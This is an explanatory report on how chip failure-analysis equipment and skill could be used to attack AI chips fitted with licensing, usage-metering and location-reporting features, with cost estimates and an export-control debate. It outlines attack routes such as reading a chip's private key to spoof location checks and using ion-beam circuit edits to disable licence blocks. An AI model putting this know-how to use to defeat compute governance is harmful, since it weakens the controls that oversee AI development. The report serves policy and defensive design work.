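# Failure-analysis equipment and skill as the basis for invasive attacks on chips

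## How failure analysis works and what it has to do with governed chips

In failure analysis, engineers open a chip, image it and measure its circuits to find out why it does not work. Every company that makes or designs advanced chips depends on it, and a separate industry sells the equipment, including electron microscopes, ion beams that cut metal at nanometre scale, and needles fine enough to touch a single transistor. The equipment works the same way whoever owns the chip, so a laboratory that can trace a broken wire in its own product can also open a chip whose designer wanted certain circuits to stay out of reach, and read or change what is inside. Security engineers call this an invasive attack, meaning one that opens the chip's package and reaches the silicon.

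For decades the usual targets of invasive attacks were the chips in bank cards, pay-TV decoders and printer cartridges. AI policy may add governed chips, which are AI chips with built-in features that report, limit or license their use. Researchers and some legislators, mostly in the United States, want AI chips to have these features. The features do little good if the chip's holder can remove them, and how hard that is depends a good deal on who has failure-analysis tools and the skill to use them.

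### The path of one faulty chip

Manufacturers inspect their wafers heavily during production but still discover many faults only when a finished chip fails its electrical test. Kirby and Gu, in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a 2024 white paper from the instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific, report that these late discoveries are becoming more common as tolerances tighten, and that many of the defects are subtle, such as a signal that arrives slightly late rather than a wire with an obvious gap. Manufacturers need failure analysis because a cause that nobody finds keeps spoiling chips. Firms that design chips and leave the manufacturing to a foundry need it too, because they have to show the foundry what went wrong. The capability therefore spreads well beyond the handful of companies with leading factories.

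When a processor fails its test, diagnostic software works back from the wrong outputs to a suspect region. If the chip is already packaged, engineers can often learn more about the fault before they open the package. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor electrical and physical failure analysis of advanced logic devices* describes one method, which uses a sensitive thermal camera to trace the fault to a particular piece of silicon or connection inside the package. X-ray and acoustic imaging serve a similar purpose. The engineers then remove the packaging material, mechanically or with chemicals, to expose the silicon.

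Silicon lets infrared light through, so a laser can reach the transistors from the back of the chip. Laser probing reads the electrical state of circuits from the reflected light. It narrows the search for a fault to a few hundred nanometres, an area that still contains many transistors on a recent chip. Electron-beam probing does a similar job with electrons, on a chip that is running and connected to a tester. Kirby and Gu put its resolution at about ten times finer, enough to single out a few transistors.

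The laboratory's basic imaging tool is the scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps an electron beam over a surface and shows wires far too small for any optical microscope. But it mostly shows surfaces, and an advanced chip has ten or more layers of wiring above its transistors, so analysts have to remove the upper layers to see the lower ones.

A focused ion beam (FIB) does that job. It cuts, images and deposits material at nanometre scale with a beam of ions, traditionally gallium. A plasma FIB uses a plasma source instead, often xenon, and removes material much faster. Laboratories commonly buy a dual-beam system, which combines a FIB with an SEM so that the operator can watch the cut. Kirby and Gu give the example of a chip from the 5 nm process node, a generation of chip manufacturing named in nanometres although no feature has exactly that size. A xenon beam stripped the chip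 from the tenth wiring layer down to the transistor contacts, and the electric current through the sample stage showed when the beam reached each layer.

Once the contacts are bare, a nanoprober places very fine needles on single transistors or wires to measure them. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* compares this to an electrician testing points in household wiring with a multimeter. The company's current model sets down up to eight needles at once. Engineers may alternate between measuring and stripping away another layer until they have narrowed the fault to one component. They then cut out a slice a few tens of nanometres thick and put it in a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the slice and shows the defect almost atom by atom.

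Thermo Fisher puts the success rate of that last step on the most advanced chips at below 5 per cent without nanoprobing and above 90 per cent with it. Thermo Fisher sells nanoprobers, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The order of the work is not in dispute, and *Advanced failure analysis and fault isolation in FinFET-based devices*, from the competing manufacturer TESCAN, describes the same sequence of delayering, electrical measurement and final imaging.

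A failure-analysis engineer has two advantages that an attacker may lack. The company has the design files, so the engineer knows what each wire is for, and the chip does not have to survive the analysis.

### What a governed chip would do

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for building rules into hardware. According to the report, much of the technology already exists. The iPhone uses on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Most proposals for AI chips involve some mix of licensing, usage metering and location reporting.

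Under licensing, the chip runs only with a valid permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a permit is a signed digital file that covers a set amount of computing. The chip holds the issuer's public key, checks the signature, counts the work it does, and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. Each permit carries the identity of one chip and a number that increases with each new permit, so the owner cannot share it or use it twice. As a commercial precedent, Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors.

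Usage metering consists only of counting. Counters on the chip record operations, clock cycles or data traffic, and the chip signs the total with a private key so that a regulator can trust its source. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but ranks them as the weakest option against a determined opponent because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can reach them. A more ambitious design by the researcher James Petrie would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks over the chip. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

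Location reporting relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the challenge cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in known places can narrow the area further. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five categories of location check and found that only this kind of timing and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to qualify.

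Location reporting is also the feature closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism that shows whether they have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, with periodic audits and timed pings among the options. In November 2026 Congress was negotiating the bill's inclusion in the annual defence act. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the bill, had at first wanted rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the requirement Rehman quotes covers only verification. The industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's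 representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

On-chip metering is further off. Ansari classifies it as needing research and development, and cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to 4 years to build it and that it would take 4 more years to spread. So nobody outside a laboratory has yet had a fully governed AI chip to attack, and most of the evidence on how well one would resist attack comes from chips made for other purposes.

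### When the owner is the attacker

The security on a governed chip has to withstand the chip's owner, who has physical possession of it for as long as they like. O'Gara and colleagues stress how unusual this is. The security in an ordinary phone or bank card mostly protects the owner, or the owner's bank, against thieves.

That may be manageable with a private company, which has good reason to leave the chip alone if it fears inspectors, fines or the loss of future supplies. CNAS argues that features which merely leave evidence of tampering could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. A state that holds the chips on its own territory is harder to deter, because inspectors need its permission to enter and no court can fine it. It can also assign a national laboratory to the problem and destroy as many samples as it needs. O'Gara and colleagues, using a scale that also appears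 in the CNAS report, call this an "openly adversarial" setting, in which the attacker will spend very heavily and does not care who finds out. A government can also get chips without buying them from their makers. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

CNAS warns that commercial chip security is "not typically designed to defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access". O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about the parts that a governed chip would probably reuse, such as secure memory, counters and the isolated zones where a processor handles sensitive data. Those parts have done well enough against the attackers their designers expected, but they would be far more valuable targets on a governed chip, so O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test them again for that role.

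Good physical protection is possible. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the IBM 4758, a module that banks used to guard their cryptographic keys. IBM wrapped the processor in a membrane full of fine conducting lines, and any break in the lines erased the keys. Anderson and a group of students at Cambridge attacked it from 2000 to 2005 and found flaws in the banking software that ran on it, but never a way through the hardware. This approach does not transfer easily to AI chips. A bank module gives off little heat, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and a sealed enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for a probe.

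*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an enclosure of this sort around a separate processor that monitors the AI chip. It distinguishes enclosures that show signs of entry from those that permanently disable the chip when somebody breaks in. Only the second kind is much use against a government that does not mind being caught.

### Reading and changing

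Failure-analysis tools can serve an attacker by reading what is in the chip or by changing it.

An attacker can learn one bit of a secret key by measuring the voltage on a wire, just as an engineer does to find out whether a signal is stuck. In principle, either can probe the wire with a laser, an electron beam or a needle. An attacker can also recover the design by stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an SEM and piecing together a map of the circuits. The map shows where the security features are and may reveal a design mistake in them. Both methods can destroy the sample, as failure analysis does.

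Circuit edit changes a finished chip by cutting or adding connections with a FIB. Chip companies use it to try out a correction before they pay for new manufacturing masks. An attacker might use it to disconnect a meter or a licence check. This is difficult because the attacker wants to keep using the chip, so its billions of other transistors must still run at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues note that SEMs and FIBs are getting cheaper, but that smaller features and more layers of metal make a given circuit harder to find and reach.

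The kind of access an attacker needs depends on the feature. Location reporting relies on the chip's private key staying secret. O'Gara and colleagues explain that if the owner can read that key and load it into another device in a permitted country, that device can answer the pings while the real chip works elsewhere. For a licence check, the key on the chip is the issuer's public one, so reading it gains the attacker nothing. The attacker has to alter the circuit or find a flaw in how it checks licences.

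Designers can respond by storing fewer secrets on the chip for an attacker to read. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying each chip by the slight differences that manufacturing leaves in it, instead of by a stored key. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. That is promising, but identifying a few chips in a laboratory is easier than identifying several hundred thousand that age and run hot in data centres.

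### Class-wide and per-chip attacks

In a class-wide attack, a laboratory works on a few chips and gets a result that opens every chip of that type. One example is the Mifare card, a contactless chip for doors and public transport. Anderson recounts how reverse engineering it compromised building locks and ticketing systems that relied on it, without anyone having to examine each additional card under a microscope.

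An attacker must repeat a per-chip attack on every chip they want to use. If the only way past a licence check is to cut one wire with a FIB, the owner of 10,000 governed chips has to open 10,000 packages and make 10,000 successful cuts, and the last chip takes as much machine time as the first.

The chip's designer partly controls which of these an attacker faces. One successful reading opens every chip of a model if they all hold the same secret, but only one chip if each has its own key, as the location schemes assume. Even with separate keys, a laboratory that has mapped the design may find a flaw that works on every copy and needs no expensive equipment to exploit. For some features, an attacker would need to open only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss limits on how many chips may work together, and observe that a few compromised chips could pass data between clusters that the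 rules keep apart. They suggest varying designs and releasing new models often to shorten the useful life of any one break.

For a class-wide attack, a state needs a few good instruments and some skilled people for as long as the research takes, and it could perhaps rent the instruments. When IBM's engineers sorted attackers into classes in 1991, they described "clever outsiders" as having only moderately sophisticated tools and "funded organizations" as having the most advanced ones. Anderson remarks that clever outsiders now rent that advanced equipment. A per-chip attack on a large stock of chips depends instead on how many instruments the attacker can keep running, with trained operators and spare parts, for months or years. Export controls could plausibly make a difference there. Do tools and skill limit what an attacker can do to a governed chip, and if so, can governments tighten that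 limit?

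## Four views on whether tools and skill hold attackers back

Researchers, officials and companies have given four main answers. Some say that anybody with a modest budget can hire the tools and a person to run them. Others think that a government can open and alter an advanced chip, but not thousands of them. The US Commerce Department treats certain tools as specialised enough to restrict. Critics of export controls expect restrictions to arrive after buyers have stocked up, or to push those buyers into making their own equipment. Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone who doubts that a government could edit 10,000 chips might still want to restrict ion beams to prevent it from gaining that ability.

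### Anyone can hire the tools

In a discussion of off-switches for AI chips on the forum LessWrong, a participant asked how much it would cost to change the logic of a finished chip, and whether anybody could do it to a whole data centre. Another participant, jonathan h, who has advertised jobs at the security firm TamperSec, replied that it was cheaper than people think, probably under $1,000.

He based this on rental costs. University laboratories rent out a FIB for $100 to $350 an hour, and some will also do the work. The University of Washington charges $165 an hour for a staff member. He estimated that a single modification takes less than an hour on the machine and, based on a study of a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, that preparing one chip beforehand takes about a day. An AI accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so if he is right, the cost of an edit would hardly deter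 its owner.

Another participant doubted that the price of working on a cheap microcontroller meant much for an Nvidia H100. The transistors on a modern chip are three-dimensional and partly buried, and the zone that an ion beam damages gets larger relative to the circuits as they shrink. jonathan h answered that the beams are still fine enough. He said a gallium beam can make edits down to about 7 nanometres, and a helium beam, at three to five times the cost, down to 1 or 2. He put the smallest features on an H100 at 9 to 12 nanometres, though he got that figure from the chatbot Claude. He also thought the thick stack of wiring on the front of the chip mattered less than it seems, because an attacker can reach the transistors from the back, where chips currently have almost no protection. That may change in two to six years if manufacturers start running the power supply through the back.

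He called changing the logic inside an H100 the most advanced invasive attack he could think of, and reading out a secret key a simpler one. His $1,000 figure is therefore roughly the price of the harder attack. He presented it as a first estimate and said a research project he was mentoring would work out more accurate costs for particular attacks within a few months.

TamperSec sells enclosures meant to stop people from making nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. Its staff therefore have a commercial reason to think such changes are easy, but also a reason to have studied the question. Others without that commercial interest have reached similar conclusions. For example, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas started from the premise that an adversary with enough time to image or modify a chip can recover its design and secrets, whatever encryption or secure start-up procedure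 it has.

If this view is right, export controls can do little to stop attackers. Controls on sales don't apply to an attacker who never buys an instrument. The attacker could send or take a few chips to a laboratory in another country.

### A state can do it, but not in bulk

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as something a chip either is or isn't, and sorts attackers into three tiers.

The lowest tier consists of companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly attack the logic, for example by modifying firmware or disguising their workloads, and Ansari thinks designers can in principle stop them with existing techniques. The middle tier consists of well-funded non-state groups that operate where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy equipment for inferring a key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or for disturbing the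 supply voltage when the chip checks a licence. Physical attacks become realistic at this level, but only on selected chips.

The top tier is governments with specialised failure-analysis laboratories. Ansari accepts that they can edit circuits with a FIB, probe them, or reverse engineer the entire chip, but argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible" even for them. Ansari worries more that a government will plant a backdoor during design, manufacturing or packaging, because that reaches every chip in the production run without anyone opening one. So governed chips can be breakable, as long as cheating costs the two lower tiers more than compliance and a state's attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

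*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the design with thousands of small security blocks. Much of the design is meant to make bulk editing as laborious as possible. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as an addition or routing a data packet left or right. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and does not work. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and once the block has verified the signature, its allowance goes up. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops again when it reaches zero.

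The blocks need regular permission rather than waiting for a shutdown command, because nobody can reliably send a command to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would still be around 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates for the signature check, hence the figure of just under 40,000 transistors.

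Petrie's design forces an attacker to disable most of the blocks without harming the circuits those blocks control, because faulty results anywhere on the chip spoil the whole computation. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. He proposes putting the security transistors right beside the working ones, so that a slightly misplaced cut breaks the chip, and giving blocks duplicate counters, so that one cut is not enough to disable a block. He also argues that the features on the nodes used for AI accelerators are smaller than the most common FIB editing tools can resolve.

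If each edit took an hour, disabling just over half the blocks on a single 10,000-block chip would take one instrument about seven months, running day and night.

Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, so losing a few would not count as failure. He designs mainly against a secret project with about $1 billion and no government behind it. He calls a state that openly attacks chips in its possession the "ambitious" case, partly because it might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. For that reason he would mix several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different algorithms and some that use no cryptography. Ansari questions whether the blocks are large enough, because circuits that resist power analysis and voltage attacks take up space and, going by experience with bank cards, 40,000 transistors looks tight.

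Others in the LessWrong discussion largely agreed with Petrie. One pointed out that an attack has to be routine enough to repeat on thousands of chips, which then have to run in a data centre for weeks without more attention. The attacker would have to change fine connections all over the chip, several layers down, without damaging the layers above. This participant thought that was completely infeasible for 10,000 chips, but said the opinion rested on general principle, not knowledge of the tools. Another said that three acquaintances, including one who had built chips at Apple and one from Intel, thought that changing a chip's logic without breaking the chip could be hard enough that even a state would look for another way in.

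### Specialised tools are worth restricting

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, added scanning electron microscopes designed for imaging chips to the list of items that need a licence. The Bureau explained in the rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, that these microscopes can be used to reverse engineer chips and recover their designs, and that the United States and other supplier countries want to protect their innovation.

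The Bureau gave the same reason for restricting software that lines up the SEM images of a chip's layers and turns them into a layout file or a list of components and their connections. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, so a laboratory that had photographed every layer would still need something like this software to interpret the images. The Bureau has therefore restricted tools for both taking the images and interpreting them. The microscope entry is fairly narrow, since it covers only SEMs designed for imaging chips.

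The Bureau describes controls that supplier countries adopt together as typically the most effective kind, a view that has also been part of US law since 2018. Controls adopted by one country alone mostly send buyers to its competitors. The international body that would normally agree on such controls requires unanimity and had not adopted these, so the United States went ahead with several partners that had introduced matching rules. Exporters can ship the listed items to those countries without an individual licence, which gives other governments some reason to adopt matching rules too.

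The controls also cover know-how. American firms need permission to share the technology for developing or producing these microscopes with new employees from certain countries, even if they work in the United States. The Bureau was more lenient about quantum computing, where it judged that the American industry could not do without foreign experts.

The Bureau wanted to stop competitors from copying designs and was not concerned with governed chips. But a recovered design also helps an attacker find a licence check, so the Bureau's reasoning readily applies to governed chips too.

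Another argument is that, as long as chips cannot keep a state out, a government that wants them to withstand attack could at least make the tools harder to get. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an overview posted on the same forum, estimates that fully tamper-proof mechanisms will take three to seven years to develop and several more to come into wide use. It says work on enclosures like those Petrie and Aarne proposed has stalled because few companies have a reason to adopt them and the research is expensive and may not earn much.

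*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that looked at thirty firms after the semiconductor export controls and found no harm to innovation, although a common complaint about such controls is that they hurt the exporting country's own industry.

### Restrictions come too late, or create competitors

Ansari summarises a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues. In the model, very strict controls can backfire by pushing the rival to innovate faster at home, while very loose ones leave permanent loopholes. Controls work best between these extremes, with well-judged enforcement and costs that the regulated firms can bear. But a government can easily make controls too strict, and it may find out only when the rival's products appear.

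*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, describes how this would happen with AI chips. In the short term, buyers who lose access smuggle chips, use types the rules do not cover, or rent computing through the cloud. In the longer term, they have a stronger economic reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites another CSIS report, from October 2024, which uses the terms "design-out" and "design-around" for Chinese efforts to do without the restricted products and warns that these efforts could make the controls less effective as a long-term barrier.

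Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) report in *Whack-a-Chip* that the Chinese company Tencent built its Hunyuan-Large model with Nvidia H20s, a less capable chip that was not under export control at the time, and made up for the weaker hardware with better software and modelling techniques. They conclude that efficiency gains have eroded much of the advantage that the controls first gave the United States.

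Encryption is an older example. The United States once classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and how the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. The comparison is limited because microscopes, unlike software, can't be copied for free. The paper also argues that controls on frontier AI know-how weaken over time because experts move to wherever the pay and facilities are best. That argument fits failure analysis better.

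These arguments are about AI models, AI chips and encryption. Applying them to microscopes and ion beams could start with the instruments a country already has. A licence requirement that began in September 2024 does not affect a microscope delivered in 2023, and a laboratory that wants to attack only a few samples may not need a newer one. Chip companies also use this equipment every day to find faults, so a Chinese manufacturer of substitute ion-beam instruments would have customers even if the government never wanted to attack a governed chip.

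The long wait for governed chips makes this worse. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering is five and a half to eight years from wide use, so a restriction on tools today would have to hold for most of that time before it had much to protect. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* raises the possibility that China's chip industry will catch up before the mechanisms are ready, in which case China could use its own chips and would have less reason to break into anyone else's.

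### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about tool-hours, the hours of use of one instrument. The $1,000 estimate from jonathan h covers one edit on one chip, while Petrie counts thousands of edits per chip. Both could be right, since nobody has yet built the chip Petrie describes, and an off-switch with a single weak point might well need only one cut. Ansari's claim about economics covers only per-chip attacks, not class-wide ones.

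They also disagree about what the tools can do on new process nodes. Petrie thinks the features on an AI accelerator are too small for a gallium beam, and jonathan h thinks they are just large enough. Measurements of which edits succeed on recent chips would help more than either estimate.

The argument that attacks are cheap assumes that attackers can rent the equipment along with a skilled operator. A university that rents out its FIB by the hour may not have an operator who can make a working edit on the most advanced chips, or it may refuse the job. If that skill is rare, it could limit attackers more than the equipment does, and export rules on instruments do not directly restrict it.

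Export controls work only if the supply of instruments is concentrated in a few cooperating countries, and the target country lacks good instruments now and would have trouble making them. The Bureau's reasoning assumes something like this. The critics assume that China either has enough instruments or soon will. The disagreement is largely factual, and sales records, factory purchases and the products of Chinese manufacturers are all relevant evidence.

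The 2024 rule names electron microscopes and layout software, but an attacker who wants to change a chip also needs a cutting tool. A government that wanted to protect governed chips would have to check whether its rules cover ion beams and nanoprobers, the servicing of machines already sold, and laboratories that export nothing but do the work for foreign customers.

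## What the tools can do on advanced chips

Petrie thinks a gallium beam is too coarse to edit an AI accelerator, while jonathan h thinks it is barely fine enough. Both compare the beam's sharpness with the size of the chip's parts. The chip's dimensions are easier to determine than the beam's, although naming process nodes in nanometres causes confusion about them.

### Node names and real dimensions

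Until the 1990s, a node's name roughly matched a length on the chip, such as that of a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. Manufacturers then kept cutting the number by about 30 per cent with each generation, although transistors no longer shrank in proportion. A smaller number now means little more than a denser chip. Even specialists sometimes treat it as a size. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023), for instance, describes the move from the 22 nm node of 2012 to the 3 nm node as a reduction in the critical length scale.

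Engineers describe the real dimensions by pitch, the distance from one wire or gate to the same point on the next. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, put the gate pitch at 51 nm and the tightest metal pitch at 30 nm for the 5 nm generation, and at 48 and 24 nm for the 3 nm generation. A wire takes up about half its pitch, so the thinnest wires are about 15 nm wide on a 5 nm chip and 12 nm on a 3 nm one. These are at the bottom of the stack, next to the transistors. Wires higher up are wider, and the top ones are hundreds of nanometres across or more. Parts of the transistors are finer than any wire. Ravikumar, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Super-resolution laser probing of integrated circuits using algorithmic methods*, describe transistors from the 7 nm node that are 55 to 60 nm across but have gates less than 10 nm wide.

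TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a process called 4N, which belongs to its 5 nm family. On LessWrong, jonathan h described the H100 as a 3 nm chip with a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 24 nm. Those are good figures for the 3 nm generation, and they fit Nvidia's newer Rubin chips better because TSMC makes those on a 3 nm process. The thinnest wires on the H100 are nearer 15 nm than the 9 to 12 nm he had in mind. This correction supports his argument, since a slightly coarser chip is slightly easier to edit.

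### Gallium beams

Most FIBs get their ions from a needle wetted with liquid gallium. A strong electric field pulls ions off the tip, lenses focus them, and the ions knock atoms out of whatever they hit. Gallium suits this work because its ions are fairly heavy, so each one removes a good deal of material. According to *Performance predictions of a focused ion beam* (2014), a FIB with a gallium source can focus a current of 1 picoampere, a trillionth of an ampere, into a spot 5 to 10 nm wide. More current cuts faster but widens the spot.

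*An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a tutorial at the International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis, the field's main conference, covers using the beam to reroute copper wires, remove transistors or change how they behave, and add simple parts such as resistors. Engineers can make these changes on a finished module and then put it back into a working system, where for many simple changes it behaves much as the corrected product would. An attacker who wants to keep using a governed chip also needs it to work after it has been modified.

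An ion beam makes a hole wider than the beam itself. The ions scatter sideways inside the material, and some of the atoms they dislodge settle on the walls, so deep holes tend to taper. Greenzweig, Drezner and colleagues at Intel explain in *Focused ion beam nano-trench shape dependence on target material* that the smallest feature a circuit editor has to make is a via, a vertical connection down to a metal line, because its walls must not extend past the edges of that line. On the lowest layer of a 5 nm chip, a via can therefore be only about 15 nm wide.

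Published gallium cuts are wider than that. *GFIS in Semiconductor Applications* describes a test on a thin slice from a 14 nm wafer, in which a neon beam separated two neighbouring contacts with a cut 14 nm wide at its narrowest point. Gallium cuts were about twice as wide, did more damage at the sides and left metal behind. *High quality nanocavities through multimodal confinement of hyperbolic polaritons* (2022) gives about 20 nm as the smallest feature that gallium could mill in a thin layer of gold, but notes that the particular machine may have caused this limit.

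A hole 28 nm wide, centred exactly on one of the thinnest wires of a 5 nm chip, would stop 8 or 9 nm short of the wires on either side. On a 3 nm chip, the margin would be about 4 nm. The operator has to place the beam that accurately while looking down a narrow shaft, and a small drift of the stage during the cut would damage a neighbouring wire.

The beam also damages the material it doesn't remove. *Enabling High-Resolution AFM Analysis of Advanced Semiconductor Devices* (2026) reports that ordinary gallium preparation leaves a disordered surface layer, streaks, and implanted gallium that conducts electricity. On nodes below 10 nm, this damage is bad enough to hide the signals an analyst wants to measure. On a commercial 7 nm chip, polishing with a gentle argon beam removed much of it. That works on an exposed surface, but an operator could hardly do it at the bottom of a deep, narrow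 hole.

The depth of the wiring is another difficulty. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) notes that most high-performance chips have more than ten metal layers on the front and that most local wiring runs in the lowest ones, so a beam can reach it in only a few places without hitting something else. The paper proposes finding those places with the chip's test data and simulations. A chip company has that data, but an outsider would first have to reconstruct much of the design.

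### Helium, neon and caesium beams

Ions of light gases such as helium and neon can make a finer spot. A gas field ion source forms these ions at a tip only a few atoms wide. An abstract on these sources in the programme of the *AVS 61st International Symposium & Exhibition* reports helium images with detail below 0.5 nm and milled structures smaller than 10 nm.

Those structures were in gold, graphene and other thin films, which most helium ions pass straight through. In a thick sample, the ions stop inside. According to *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies*, the helium then collects in bubbles, and the ions create defects far below the surface. A chip is a thick sample with working transistors just beneath the wiring. *High quality nanocavities through multimodal confinement of hyperbolic polaritons* describes a way to avoid most of the bubbles by milling on a thin membrane, but nobody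 can thin a whole AI accelerator to a membrane and still run it at several hundred watts.

Neon is a compromise between helium and gallium: it removes more material per ion than helium and leaves fewer ions behind, because it is heavier, and it focuses better than gallium. In the same experiments, a neon beam milled features of about 6 nm in the thin gold layer. The beam carried only 0.4 picoamperes, or about 2.5 million ions a second. At that rate, if each ion removed one silicon atom, a hole one micrometre in each direction would take more than five hours. Neon therefore makes sense for the last few nanometres of an edit, after a faster beam has removed most of the material.

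A third option uses caesium atoms that lasers have cooled almost to a standstill before ionising them, so that they spread out very little on the way to the sample. Steele, Schwarzkopf and Knuffman, in *High-Resolution FIB and SIMS with a Cesium Low Temperature Ion Source*, describe a beam from their company, zeroK NanoTech, that is narrower than gallium at low currents and still strong enough to cut cross-sections. On a commercial circuit-edit machine it reached a spot of about 2 nm, less than half the gallium beam's width on the same machine. Engineers have also used it to successfully edit Intel's 10 nm processors, the smallest named product node with a published edit. Intel's 10 nm process is roughly as dense as TSMC's 7 nm, which makes it about one generation older than the process used for the H100.

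### Whether a gallium beam could edit an H100

Petrie's evidence that gallium is too coarse is *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (2016), a conference paper by Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues on the limits of ion beams at the 14 nm node. They were engineers from Intel and the Canadian firm Fibics. The paper is ten years old, but two years after it, Ali and colleagues at Intel wrote in AVS's *Advanced Ion Microscopy Poster Session* (2018) that it was becoming very hard to meet all the needs of circuit edit with gallium, and presented neon as a newer alternative.

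The companies that sell circuit editing are more confident. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells one gallium editor for nodes of 14 nm and above and a newer one for nodes below 7 nm. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) says that the company's engineers have made edits for customers on nodes below 10 nm, though it acknowledges that many experts think edits below 20 nm are no longer feasible. The company also offers to produce hundreds of edited samples for demonstrations and testing. Both companies have an interest in sounding capable, but a service laboratory that could not deliver would lose its customers fairly quickly.

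I think the contradiction mostly goes away once "7 nm" has one meaning.

"Resolution" can refer to several different lengths. An editor's image resolution is 2.5 to 3.5 nm on Thermo Fisher Scientific's current machines, its spot is 5 to 10 nm wide, and its cuts are 20 to 30 nm wide. The 7 nm that jonathan h gave for gallium and the 1 to 2 nm he gave for helium describe beams, not the width of an edit on a chip. The gallium figure matches the spot, and published helium structures of about 1 to 2 nm are in thin films.

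An edit on a 5 nm chip also need not touch the smallest wires. Signals that travel more than a short distance usually pass through a layer with wider wires, where a 28 nm cut is adequate. EAG's edits are therefore compatible with Petrie's doubts. Gallium can probably edit an H100 where the wiring is wide enough, but the published cuts are too wide to work safely on the lowest layers. Petrie's idea of putting the security transistors right beside the working ones would keep the connections short and on the low layers, where gallium works least well. An off-switch with one long control wire would not have this protection.

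Recent publications do not show whether circuit edits work on new nodes. At the 2025 symposium, the session listed in ASM International's *FIB Circuit Analysis & Edit* (2025) had one paper, about editing the coarse copper wiring of a package. The equivalent session a year later, listed in ASM International's *FIB Sample Preparation & Circuit Edit* (2026), had four talks, all on preparing samples. The lack of papers on editing chips is weak evidence that edits fail on new nodes, because companies mostly edit their own unreleased products and gain nothing by publishing the results.

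Reliability matters as much as width. According to an introductory article from ASM International, even expert circuit editors sometimes fail. An occasional failure is tolerable when the job is a single cut, but attacking Petrie's design takes just over 5,000 edits on one chip. If an operator spoiled only one edit in a thousand, and each spoiled edit ruined the chip, fewer than 1 chip in 100 would survive.

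### Stripping and photographing a chip

A plasma FIB works on the same principle as a gallium one but draws its ions from ionised gas, which supplies far more current from a much broader source. It can clear an area hundreds of micrometres wide but is too blunt to cut a single fine wire. The main difficulty is keeping the surface flat. Copper and insulation wear away at different rates, and a layer on an advanced chip is only tens of nanometres thick, so a slightly uneven cut exposes two layers at once.

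The smallest node at which anyone has published a detailed account of stripping a chip is still 5 nm, in Kirby and Gu's example. Stripping is also becoming more automated. *Automated Workflow for High-Precision Delayering and Failure Analysis in 7nm Programmable Logic* (2026) describes a xenon system that identifies each metal and via layer on reaching it, adjusts itself, and prepares the area for imaging and probing with less manual effort.

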